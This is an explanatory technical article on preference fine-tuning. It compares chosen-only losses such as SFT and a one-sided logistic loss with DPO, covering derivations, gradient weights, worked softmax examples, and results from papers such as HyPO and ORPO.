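# Preference fine-tuning with chosen responses only, compared with DPO

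## What is a chosen-only preference loss, and what is DPO?

Preference fine-tuning adjusts a language model towards the kind of answer people prefer. It happens late in training, after pretraining on a large body of text and usually some training in following instructions. The data usually consists of preference pairs. Each pair contains a prompt, two responses to it, and a label showing which response a human annotator (or another language model acting as judge) preferred. The preferred response is called the chosen response, and the other is called the rejected response.

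Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, is the best-known way to train on such pairs without reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization*, and many well-known models, including Llama 3 Instruct, have since used it or a variant. DPO raises the likelihood of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one. A chosen-only loss depends on the data only through the likelihood of the chosen responses. Its simplest form is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, a much older technique. Rejected responses cost money to collect and take compute to process, so it is useful to know what they contribute. The question also matters mathematically, because one step in the derivation of DPO needs two responses.

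### The likelihood of a whole response

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt $x$ and the tokens so far. The likelihood of a whole response $y$ with $T$ tokens is the product of these probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\cdot\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x,y_1)\cdots\pi_\theta(y_T\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{T-1})$$

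Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and π stands for "policy", a term from reinforcement learning. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the prompt plus the text so far as the state, the next token as the action, and the finished response as the trajectory.

A product of many numbers below one gets small fast. If each token of a 200-token response has probability one half, the whole response has a likelihood of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. Researchers therefore work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum and gives about −139 here.

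Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts $\theta$ to maximize the log-likelihood of responses that someone considers worth imitating, given their prompts. In practice this is next-token prediction on the response text. The calculation uses no second response and no measure of how good the response is.

### From a reward to the DPO loss

DPO starts from the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older and heavier method. Suppose a function $r(x,y)$ scores how good response $y$ is for prompt $x$. The goal is a policy that earns a high average reward and stays near a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the model from before preference training:

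$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far π is from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, as the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses sampled from π. The coefficient β sets how strongly this distance is penalized, so a small β lets the policy move far. Without the penalty, the policy could drift to responses on which the reward is no longer accurate, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

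This problem has an exact solution. Both terms are averages over the same samples, so they merge into a single average of $r-\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

That would itself be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution, but its values do not sum to one. Dividing the denominator by its own sum repairs this. The sum is the partition function:

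$$Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

What remains to minimise is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$, with

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the optimum is $\pi^*$. This is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and the probabilities then rescaled to sum to one.

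Rafailov and colleagues then run this equation backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\rho^*(x,y)+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Here $\rho^*(x,y)$ is the log-ratio of the optimal policy, which is the log-likelihood of the response under $\pi^*$ minus its log-likelihood under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The log-ratio $\rho_\theta(x,y)$ is the same quantity for $\pi_\theta$, the policy in training. DPO treats $\beta$ times the log-ratio as the implicit reward of a response.

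The last ingredient is an account of how annotators choose. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons, makes the probability that $y_w$ (the winner) beats $y_l$ (the loser) depend on the two rewards like this:

$$p(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The model depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding ten to both changes nothing. It is an idealisation. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) points out that human preferences are sometimes circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. No reward function can reproduce such a cycle.

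Now put the rewritten reward into the Bradley-Terry formula. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Both responses answer the same prompt, so it is the same number each time, and it disappears. Replacing the unknown $\pi^*$ with the trainable $\pi_\theta$ and maximising the probability of the annotators' labels gives the DPO loss for one pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\rho_\theta(x,y_w)-\beta\,\rho_\theta(x,y_l)\Big)$$

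The quantity in the large brackets is the margin. When training starts from the reference model, every margin is initially zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as the margin grows.

### Why the subtraction matters

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which is too many to compute. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences of 200 tokens alone. Sampling doesn't help much, because $Z(x)$ equals the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over responses drawn from the reference model, and rare responses with very high rewards dominate that average. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) calculates that if rewards follow a standard normal distribution and β = 0.1, a reasonably precise estimate takes about 10⁴⁰ samples.

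DPO avoids the problem only because it subtracts one response's reward from the other's, which cancels the term. With a single response per prompt, the term remains, and *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang and colleagues, 2024) concludes that it must then be learned explicitly, as a separate function of the prompt.

An invented example shows what is at stake. Take a prompt with only three possible responses, and set β = 1.

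| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Optimal probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 2 | 0.78 | +0.45 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.17 | −0.55 |
| C | 0.20 | 0 | 0.04 | −1.55 |

Here $Z(x)$ is 4.71 and its logarithm is 1.55, so each response's log-ratio is its reward minus 1.55. A's log-ratio minus B's is 1, the same as the difference in their rewards. The 1.55 cancels in the subtraction, so this difference can be calculated without knowing $Z(x)$.

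Bradley-Terry annotators comparing B with C would choose B 73% of the time. Yet the optimal policy gives B less probability than the reference model did, because A is better than both. DPO's loss on the pair (B, C) allows this, since it constrains only the difference between B and C. A loss built on B alone doesn't depend on A or C, and it pushes B's likelihood up.

The implicit reward is a valid reward function, but that doesn't mean a single response can replace a pair. Rafailov and colleagues show that reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy, and β times the log-ratio is the member of each such family for which $Z(x)=1$. The constant cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, but it matters for a single response. An implicit reward of zero means "as likely as under the reference model", and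 a label that means "better than the other one" contains no information about where either response stands relative to that zero.

Matrenok and colleagues found a way to compute $Z(x)$ exactly. They replace each reward with its quantile among the rewards of the reference model's own responses to the prompt. If the original rewards are continuous, the quantiles of the reference model's responses are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so $Z(x)$ equals $\beta(e^{1/\beta}-1)$ for every prompt. But the method needs numerical scores for the response and for a batch of comparison responses, which a "chosen" label doesn't provide.

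The cancellation also has a drawback for DPO. Lowering both log-ratios by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss does not prevent them from falling together. The likelihood of chosen responses often falls during DPO training, and Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, attribute this to the missing constraint.

### Pairs, single labels and good responses

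Preference pairs have the form (prompt, chosen response, rejected response). Richemond and colleagues argued in 2024 that these pairs are scarce and expensive because they usually require paid raters, and that comparisons get harder as both responses improve. The argument is now weaker where an AI judge is acceptable, because producing pairs then takes compute rather than paid raters. Lambert writes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his online book on RLHF, that most popular preference datasets are now synthetic, with a strong model rating other models' outputs to produce the labels.

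Unpaired feedback labels each response as good or bad without pairing it with another response to the same prompt. The standard example is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in a chat product. Users produce far more of these labels than raters produce comparisons, and methods such as Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) train on them directly.

Some datasets contain only good responses, such as answers written by experts, worked solutions, and model outputs that passed a filter.

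Pairs are easy to convert into less informative kinds of data. Splitting each pair into a good and a bad example produces what looks like unpaired feedback, and deleting the bad examples leaves only the chosen responses. However, the split assumes that chosen responses are good and rejected ones are bad in absolute terms, when "chosen" only means better than one particular alternative. Both responses in a pair may be worse than what the model already writes, or both may be better, and the labels are the same in either case.

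### Two losses without a rejected response

The simplest chosen-only loss is the negative log-likelihood, which is what SFT on the chosen responses minimises:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}=-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

The chosen-only loss contains no β and no reference model. Subtracting $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)$ from the log-likelihood would not change the gradient, because that term is constant during training. Rafailov and colleagues used this loss as a baseline, which they called Preferred-FT, and to build a reference model when no suitable one existed. For single-turn dialogue, they first fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on the chosen responses and then ran DPO from there. SFT on the chosen responses is therefore often a first step towards DPO, and comparing the two is partly a question of whether running DPO afterwards is worthwhile.

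The other chosen-only loss is DPO's own with the rejected term deleted, a one-sided logistic loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{one-sided}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\rho_\theta(x,y_w)\Big)$$

This loss keeps β and the reference model. Like DPO's loss, it starts at 0.69 when the policy equals the reference model. With β = 0.1, it falls to 0.13 once the log-likelihood of the chosen response has risen by 20. After that it can fall only a little further, whereas the negative log-likelihood keeps falling at the same rate.

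In the derivation of DPO, β times the log-ratio equals $r(x,y)-\beta\log Z(x)$ at the optimum. The one-sided loss therefore treats every example as a Bradley-Terry comparison between the chosen response and a hypothetical response whose reward is $\beta\log Z(x)$. In the example with three responses, that reward is 1.55, so A would usually be preferred to the hypothetical response and B usually would not. The loss counts the chosen response as preferred every time, although no annotator made this comparison.

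### Reasons to leave the rejected response out

The simplest reason to train on chosen responses only is that often there are no rejected ones. A hospital with ten thousand carefully written answers to patients' questions, for example, has demonstrations but nothing to contrast them with. It could generate rejected responses, but that adds a step and requires deciding what a suitable rejected response looks like.

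The losses also differ in how much compute they need. The code that Lambert reproduces from the original DPO implementation takes four log-likelihoods per pair, for the chosen and rejected responses under both the policy and the reference model. The one-sided logistic loss needs only the two for the chosen response, and the negative log-likelihood needs only the chosen response's log-likelihood under the policy. Developers can compute the reference model's values once before training and store them, which according to Lambert halves peak memory use. DPO then needs two forward passes per pair during training, while either chosen-only loss needs one. The negative log-likelihood doesn't use a reference model and has no β to tune.

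A chosen-only loss also has no term that pushes any response's likelihood down. DPO does, and its side effects are well known. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) describes how the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses can fall together, with the lost probability going to responses outside the dataset. Lambert writes that the exact impact of this in practice is not well known, and Im and colleagues observe that DPO improves a model's output even while the likelihood of the chosen responses drops.

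Finally, the rejected responses may not contribute much. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reports that the result depends mainly on the quality of the chosen responses, that the quality of the rejected ones has a limited effect, and that DPO in an online setting effectively reduces to SFT on the chosen responses. Only the last claim bears directly on removing the rejected responses. The finding that their quality matters little comes from training runs that all included rejected responses.

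According to Lambert, the Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 teams, who released open models in 2025, worked from nearly the opposite idea, that the difference between the chosen and rejected responses matters more than which models wrote them. They took their chosen responses from Qwen 3 32B and their rejected ones from Qwen 3 0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller. If they are right, a chosen-only loss discards the most useful part of the data.

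## How does the gradient of a chosen-only loss differ from DPO's?

Each training step moves the model's parameters a small distance against the gradient of the loss. Rejected responses affect DPO training only through that gradient, so comparing the two losses' gradients shows what a chosen-only loss lacks.

Statisticians call the gradient of a log-likelihood the score. Each response in a pair has one:

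$$s_w=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x),\qquad s_l=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$$

A score has one component per parameter, so in a large model it has billions. Moving the parameters slightly along $s_w$ makes the chosen response more likely, and moving them slightly against $s_l$ makes the rejected response less likely.

### Deriving the DPO gradient

DPO's loss for one pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $m=\beta\rho_\theta(x,y_w)-\beta\rho_\theta(x,y_l)$ is the margin. Lambert works out its gradient with the chain rule. The derivative of $\sigma(m)$ is $\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))$, so the derivative of $-\log\sigma(m)$ is $-(1-\sigma(m))$, which equals $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference model doesn't change during training, so its log-likelihoods vanish on differentiation and the gradient of the margin is $\beta(s_w-s_l)$. Multiplying the two parts gives

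$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(s_w-s_l\big)$$

Gradient descent therefore moves the parameters along $s_w-s_l$, with a weight of $\beta\sigma(-m)$. The sigmoid factor is 0.5 at the start of training, when the margin $m$ is zero. It falls to 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. If the policy has moved the wrong way and the margin is −2, the factor is 0.88.

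A pair's weight in DPO's gradient depends on how far the model has already moved on that pair. It doesn't depend on how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen response, because the label records only which response won. Lambert is referring to this limit of the labels when he writes that DPO treats every pair with equal weight.

Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO without the weight in its gradient can make the language model degenerate. This may be because the loss then has no lower bound. With a constant weight, $-(s_w-s_l)$ is the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$, and the log-likelihood of the rejected response can fall forever. SFT also has a constant weight, but its loss is bounded below because a log-likelihood can't rise above zero.

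*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) splits DPO into two losses whose gradients add up to DPO's gradient. The first is the SFT loss on the chosen response multiplied by a weight, and the second is the SFT loss on the rejected response multiplied by the negative of that weight. The training code computes the weight from the current model and treats it as a constant when differentiating. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes the same structure as SFT with a learning rate that differs between responses, changes during training and is negative for rejected responses.

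The rejected response helps set the weight in DPO's gradient and also contributes a direction, $-s_l$. A developer could keep the weight and drop $-s_l$. This hybrid would have SFT's direction and DPO's weight, but it wouldn't be a chosen-only loss, because computing the weight still requires a rejected response.

### Every chosen-only loss is reweighted SFT

Take any loss that depends on an example only through the log-likelihood of the chosen response, $\ell=\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$, and that falls as $\ell$ rises. Call it $f(\ell)$. The function may contain anything that stays fixed during training, such as β, the length of the response, or the reference model's log-likelihood for it. By the chain rule,

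$$\nabla_\theta f(\ell)=f'(\ell)\,s_w=-w\,s_w,\qquad w=-f'(\ell)>0$$

SFT's gradient is $-s_w$, so every loss of this kind has SFT's gradient for that example, multiplied by a positive number. A reference model can change the size of an example's gradient but not its direction.

For a chosen response, a range of losses have gradients in the direction $s_w$ and differ only in the weight $w$. Dividing the log-likelihood by the number of tokens $T$ gives $w=1/T$. Maximising the likelihood instead of its logarithm gives $w=\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$, which is so close to zero for a long response that the model would learn almost nothing. KTO's weight for a response labelled good is small when the log-ratio is very high or very low.

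DPO doesn't fit the pattern, because $s_l$ is a different vector from $s_w$ and no positive weight on $s_w$ can reproduce $s_w-s_l$ in general.

There are two limits to the result. It applies to losses that see the response as a whole, through a single number. A loss that gives each token its own weight can change the direction even within one response. (DPO doesn't do this either. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* lists its learning rate as one per response.)

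The result also holds for one example at a time, while a real update adds up the gradients of many. Suppose a batch contains two chosen responses, one with a log-ratio of 0 and one with a log-ratio of +30. With β = 0.1, the one-sided logistic loss gives them sigmoid factors of 0.5 and 0.047, so the first counts more than ten times as much as the second. SFT weights them equally. The summed gradients of the two losses therefore usually point in different directions, and the model can learn different things from the same data.

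### The weights side by side

The last two columns below use β = 0.1. The final column is for a pair with a chosen log-ratio of −10 and a rejected log-ratio of −40.

| Loss | Direction of the step | Weight | At the start | At −10 and −40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the chosen responses | $s_w$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One-sided logistic | $s_w$ | $\beta\sigma(-\beta\rho_\theta(x,y_w))$ | 0.05 | 0.073 |
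| DPO | $s_w-s_l$ | $\beta\sigma(-m)$ | 0.05 | 0.0047 |

In the final column, the chosen response has become about 22,000 times less likely than it was under the reference model. The rejected response has fallen much further, so the margin is 0.1 × (−10 + 40) = 3 and DPO's sigmoid factor is 0.047. DPO therefore barely updates the model on this pair. The one-sided loss doesn't use the rejected response, so its factor is σ(1) = 0.73, which is higher than at the start because the chosen response has become less likely.

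If both log-ratios instead rise by 20, DPO has the larger weight. Its margin is still zero, so its weight stays at 0.5, while the one-sided loss's weight falls to 0.12. DPO's weight depends on the difference between the two log-ratios, the one-sided weight depends on the chosen response's log-ratio alone, and SFT's weight is constant.

Most developers train with AdamW, which divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so a constant factor shared by all examples has almost no effect. The table therefore doesn't show that SFT moves the model twenty times as far as DPO in its first step. The learning rate sets the scale of the step. *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, for instance, used a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for DPO and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for continued SFT, both with AdamW. Relative weights still matter, both between examples and between the terms of a combined loss.

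One common combined loss adds α times the negative log-likelihood of the chosen response to DPO's loss. The weight on $s_w$ then becomes $\beta\sigma(-m)+\alpha$, while the weight on $s_l$ stays at $\beta\sigma(-m)$. *Rethinking DPO* notes that with β = 0.1 and α = 1, the added term contributes at least ten times as much to the weight on $s_w$ as DPO does. At the start of training, it contributes twenty times as much. As margins grow, DPO's contribution shrinks towards zero while α stays constant, so the combined loss gradually becomes SFT on the chosen responses.

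These ratios assume that the added term sums the log-likelihood over the whole response. Averaging over tokens instead effectively divides α by the number of tokens, so the same α can give very different weights in two papers. For a 200-token response, for example, averaging with α = 1 gives a weight of 0.005, a tenth of DPO's at the start of training.

### A worked example with three responses

To see what the extra direction does, take a prompt with only three possible responses: A is chosen, B is rejected, and C appears nowhere in the data. The model stores one number for each response, its logit $z$, and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

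$$\pi_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_A}+e^{z_B}+e^{z_C}}$$

The starting probabilities are 0.1 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.3 for C. The logits are the parameters here, so each score has three components. Differentiating $\log\pi_A$ gives $e_A-\pi$, where $e_A$ is the vector with a one for A and zeros elsewhere:

$$s_A=e_A-\pi=(0.9,\,-0.6,\,-0.3)$$

SFT raises the logit of the chosen response, A, and lowers the logit of every other response in proportion to that response's current probability. It receives no information about B or C, so their logits fall only because probabilities have to sum to one.

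B's score is $e_B-\pi$. In DPO's difference the two $\pi$ terms cancel:

$$s_A-s_B=(e_A-\pi)-(e_B-\pi)=e_A-e_B=(1,\,-1,\,0)$$

So DPO raises A's logit, lowers B's by the same amount, and leaves C's alone.

If the learning rate times the weight is 0.5, one DPO step adds 0.5 to A's logit and subtracts 0.5 from B's. One SFT step adds 0.45 to A's logit and subtracts 0.30 from B's and 0.15 from C's. The table shows the resulting probabilities, along with a second case in which B starts out rare.

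| | A (chosen) | B (rejected) | C (unlabelled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B common: start** | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| After a DPO step | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After an SFT step | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| **B rare: start** | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| After a DPO step | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| After an SFT step | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.73 |

When B is common, DPO raises A's probability slightly more than SFT does and lowers B's considerably more. Under DPO, A gains 0.10 and B loses 0.16. The remaining 0.06 goes to C, which rises from 0.30 to 0.36 even though it isn't in the dataset. This is a small-scale example of the shift towards responses outside the dataset that *Rethinking DPO* describes. Under SFT, C's logit falls, but B's falls further, and C's probability ends up where it began.

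When B is rare, SFT raises A's probability more than DPO does. SFT pushes C down hard because C holds most of the probability, while half of DPO's push goes to lowering B, which the model rarely produced anyway. The drawback of SFT is that B's probability also rises slightly, from 0.05 to 0.06. A chosen-only loss contains no information that B is worse than C.

In this example, DPO with a multiplier of 0.5 raises the probability of unlabelled responses if the rejected response is more than $e^{0.5}\approx1.65$ times as likely as the chosen one, and otherwise lowers it or leaves it unchanged. It always raises the probability of A, the chosen response, whatever the starting probabilities. The falling chosen likelihoods in real DPO runs must therefore come from something this example lacks, such as parameters that several responses share.

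The softmax also explains why DPO needs a factor like the sigmoid more than SFT does. SFT slows down by itself as A's probability approaches one, because $e_A-\pi$ shrinks to zero. But the length of $e_B-\pi$ stays at one or more as B's probability approaches zero, so a loss that pushed B down at constant weight would go on lowering B's logit long after the model had stopped producing B.

*Rethinking DPO* concludes that DPO's updates become unbounded as the rejected response's probability goes to zero, because the derivative of the loss with respect to that probability contains the factor $1/\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$. But the network outputs logits, and the derivative of the softmax contributes a factor of $\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$ that cancels the fraction. The gradient with respect to the logits therefore continues to push the rejected response's probability down but stays bounded.

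A real model has a softmax for every token, which adds another difference. Suppose the chosen response is "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and the rejected one is the same sentence ending in "Sydney". The tokens before the city contribute equally to both log-likelihoods, so they cancel in $s_w-s_l$. DPO therefore trains only on the choice between Canberra and Sydney, while SFT also trains on the opening words, which the model may already predict well. If the sentences continued after the city, even identical later tokens would have different contexts, so their contributions would no longer cancel exactly.

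### Do responses outside the data keep their likelihood?

C never appears in the comparison data, but its likelihood rises from 0.30 to 0.36. This conflicts with Theorem 4.1 in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, which states that a step of gradient descent on the DPO loss leaves the likelihood of any response absent from the data exactly unchanged.

According to the paper's proof, a gradient step with learning rate $\alpha$ changes each response's log-ratio by $-\alpha$ times the derivative of the loss with respect to that log-ratio, plus a negligible error. The loss doesn't contain C's log-ratio, so the derivative is zero and C's log-ratio stays the same apart from that error.

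The proof treats the log-ratios as if a step could change each one independently, but a real policy's probabilities must sum to one. Applying the proof's update to the example gives 0.165 for A, 0.364 for B and 0.300 for C, which total only 0.829. Dividing by 0.829 gives 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, the same as the DPO row in the table, so the theorem is correct about C's logit but not about its likelihood.

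For a policy with parameters $\theta$, the change in C's log-likelihood also depends on how its score lines up with the scores of the responses in the pair. To first order,

$$\Delta\log\pi_C\approx\eta\,\big(s_C\cdot s_A-s_C\cdot s_B\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the multiplier. In the softmax example the bracket works out to $\pi_B-\pi_A=0.5$, which is positive, so C goes up. The theorem requires the bracket to be zero for every response outside the data.

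That would be very strange in a neural network. A paraphrase of the chosen response uses many of the same parameters, and its score overlaps with $s_w$, so training on one raises the probability of the other. Taken literally, the theorem would rule out this generalisation, and preference training would affect only the exact strings in the dataset.

The assumption that log-ratios can vary freely fits chosen-only losses even worse than it fits DPO. Under it, an SFT step would raise the probability of the chosen response A without lowering that of any other response, and repeated steps would take A's probability above one. A chosen-only loss lowers a response's probability only through normalisation, which the proof leaves out.

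Part of the paper's argument still holds, because the DPO loss contains no information that would separate good unlabelled responses from bad ones. In the softmax example, a DPO step multiplies the probability of every unlabelled response by the same factor, about 1.21. If C were ten different responses, some excellent and some terrible, all ten would gain in the same proportion. So the advice the paper draws from the theorem, to make sure the data includes high-reward responses, still makes sense.

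The paper's Proposition 4.2 needs the same correction. According to the proposition, DPO raises the likelihood of a response in the data if the current model underestimates how often that response wins its comparisons, and lowers it if the model overestimates this. That is guaranteed only without normalisation, because with normalisation a response whose win rate is slightly underestimated can still lose probability if the same step raises a more likely response by much more.

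### When the reference model ranks a pair wrongly

The reference model affects DPO's weight through the margin, $\beta(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\text{ref}})$, and can make the weight shrink too early. Here $\Delta_\theta$ is the policy's log-likelihood of the chosen response minus its log-likelihood of the rejected one, and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is the same difference under the reference model. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines pairs with a negative $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$, where the reference model assigns a higher likelihood to the rejected response than to the chosen one.

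In their example, β is 1, $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is −3 and $\Delta_\theta$ has reached −1. The policy still gives the rejected response nearly three times the likelihood of the chosen one. But $\Delta_\theta$ is 2 higher than $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$, so the weight has dropped to σ(−2) = 0.119. They call this "premature satisfaction". Users sample only from the policy, so improving on the reference model may not be enough to change what they see.

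Such pairs are common. Yuan and colleagues measured $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ for three versions of Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Even the best version, which had already been through preference training, gave the rejected response a higher likelihood in about 45% of pairs. But they compared whole-response likelihoods without adjusting for length, and longer responses tend to have lower likelihoods, so some of these pairs may be ranked this way only because the chosen response is longer.

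The example also makes the effect look faster than it usually is, because β = 1 is large for DPO. With β = 0.01, the value used in the controlled experiment, the same log-likelihoods give a weight factor of 0.495, and the policy would have to improve on the reference model by 200 in log-likelihood before the factor fell to 0.12. A long response can produce a difference that large, but only after a lot of training.

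The proposed fix, Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), replaces $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ with zero whenever it is negative and otherwise leaves DPO unchanged. At small β, this affects training from the first step. DPO starts every pair with a factor of 0.5, but if $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is −100 and β is 0.01, HyPO starts that pair at 0.73. So part of HyPO's effect is to give more weight to pairs that the reference model ranks incorrectly, well before any premature slowdown could occur.

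Yuan and colleagues separately trained the same Llama 3 8B SFT checkpoint with DPO, with HyPO, and with DPO plus a small SFT term on the chosen responses. They tried five coefficients for the SFT term and kept the best, 0.03. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a GPT-4 judge prefers the model's answers to those of a GPT-4 baseline, and its length-controlled version corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. The agreement rate is the share of held-out pairs in which the trained policy assigns a higher probability to the chosen response than to the rejected one.

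| Loss | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3% | 21.9% | 55.9% |
| DPO + SFT on the chosen | 26.1% | 21.9% | 56.3% |
| HyPO | 28.8% | 28.5% | 60.4% |

The paper's headline average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO comes from a version of HyPO that also uses a stronger reference model and requires a larger margin. The table is the fairer comparison, and the gain there is still substantial for such a small change.

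HyPO keeps the direction for each pair at $s_w-s_l$ and changes only the weight, which raised length-controlled win rate by 4.5 points. A reference model in a chosen-only loss also changes only the weight of each example. It can still help or hurt, because which examples get the most weight can matter a good deal.

HyPO can do more harm than DPO when an annotator picked the worse response and the reference model correctly favors the better one. DPO's gradient shrinks early, which limits the damage, while HyPO keeps training the model toward the worse response. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

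The gradient of the one-sided logistic loss can similarly shrink too early. Suppose the reference model gives a chosen response a log-likelihood of −400, while the answers it normally writes are around −100. With β = 0.1, the sigmoid factor falls to 0.12 once the policy raises the chosen response to −380, which is still extremely unlikely compared with the model's usual answers. SFT has no reference model and keeps its weight at 1, so it continues to raise the response's likelihood at full weight, even if the response is a bad one.

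## What happens to the likelihood of chosen and rejected responses during training?

A language model computes the probability of every response with the same parameters, so a DPO step that makes the rejected response less likely can make the chosen one less likely too. If each response had its own logit, a DPO step would always make the chosen response more likely.

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, ran DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries with human preferences, and tracked log-likelihoods on held-out pairs. The gap between the chosen and rejected responses' log-likelihoods widened for both models they trained, but both log-likelihoods rose for Mistral 7B and fell for Llama-3 8B. They attribute this to what they call gradient entanglement, in which the change in each response's likelihood depends on the other response's gradient.

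### When a DPO step lowers the chosen response

A DPO step moves the parameters by $\eta(s_w-s_l)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate times the pair's weight. If the step is small, a response's log-likelihood changes by the dot product of its own score with that movement:

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\approx\eta\,\big(\|s_w\|^2-s_w\cdot s_l\big)$$

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\approx\eta\,\big(s_w\cdot s_l-\|s_l\|^2\big)$$

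So the chosen response becomes less likely when

$$s_w\cdot s_l>\|s_w\|^2$$

Subtracting the second change from the first gives $\eta\|s_w-s_l\|^2$, which is positive unless $s_w=s_l$. The gap therefore widens whether both likelihoods rise, both fall, or the chosen one rises while the rejected one falls.

The dot product equals the two scores' lengths multiplied together and by the cosine of the angle between the scores, so the condition holds exactly when that cosine exceeds $\|s_w\|/\|s_l\|$. Because a cosine is at most one, the chosen response's likelihood can fall only if the rejected response has the longer score and the two scores point in similar directions. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues observed that the rejected score is often the longer one.

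Suppose a model has two parameters and the scores are $s_w=(1,2)$ and $s_l=(1,3)$. Then $\|s_w\|^2=5$, $\|s_l\|^2=10$ and $s_w\cdot s_l=7$. For each unit of $\eta$, a DPO step changes the chosen log-likelihood by 5 − 7 = −2 and the rejected one by 7 − 10 = −3. The gap widens by 1, so DPO's loss goes down even though the chosen response is now less likely.

### What SFT does to the rejected response

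An SFT step on the same pair moves the parameters by $\eta s_w$. The chosen log-likelihood changes by $\eta\|s_w\|^2$, which can't be negative, and the rejected one changes by $\eta\,s_w\cdot s_l$. In the example these changes are +5 and +7, so SFT raises both log-likelihoods but shrinks the gap between them by 2.

A small SFT step raises the log-likelihood of the rejected response by more than that of the chosen one when $s_w\cdot s_l>\|s_w\|^2$. This is exactly the condition under which a small DPO step makes the chosen response less likely. Dropping the rejected response from the loss avoids that fall, but the two scores still overlap.

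In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small open model, on only the chosen responses from HH-RLHF, a set of human-labelled dialogues. The log-likelihood of the rejected responses rose along with that of the chosen ones. Their own method, Odds Ratio Preference Optimization, keeps the SFT loss and adds λ times a penalty, which shrinks as the odds of the chosen response grow relative to those of the rejected one. With λ = 1 and the same model and data, the rejected log-likelihood fell, while the chosen one was about as high as when training on chosen responses alone. Both results come from this one small model.

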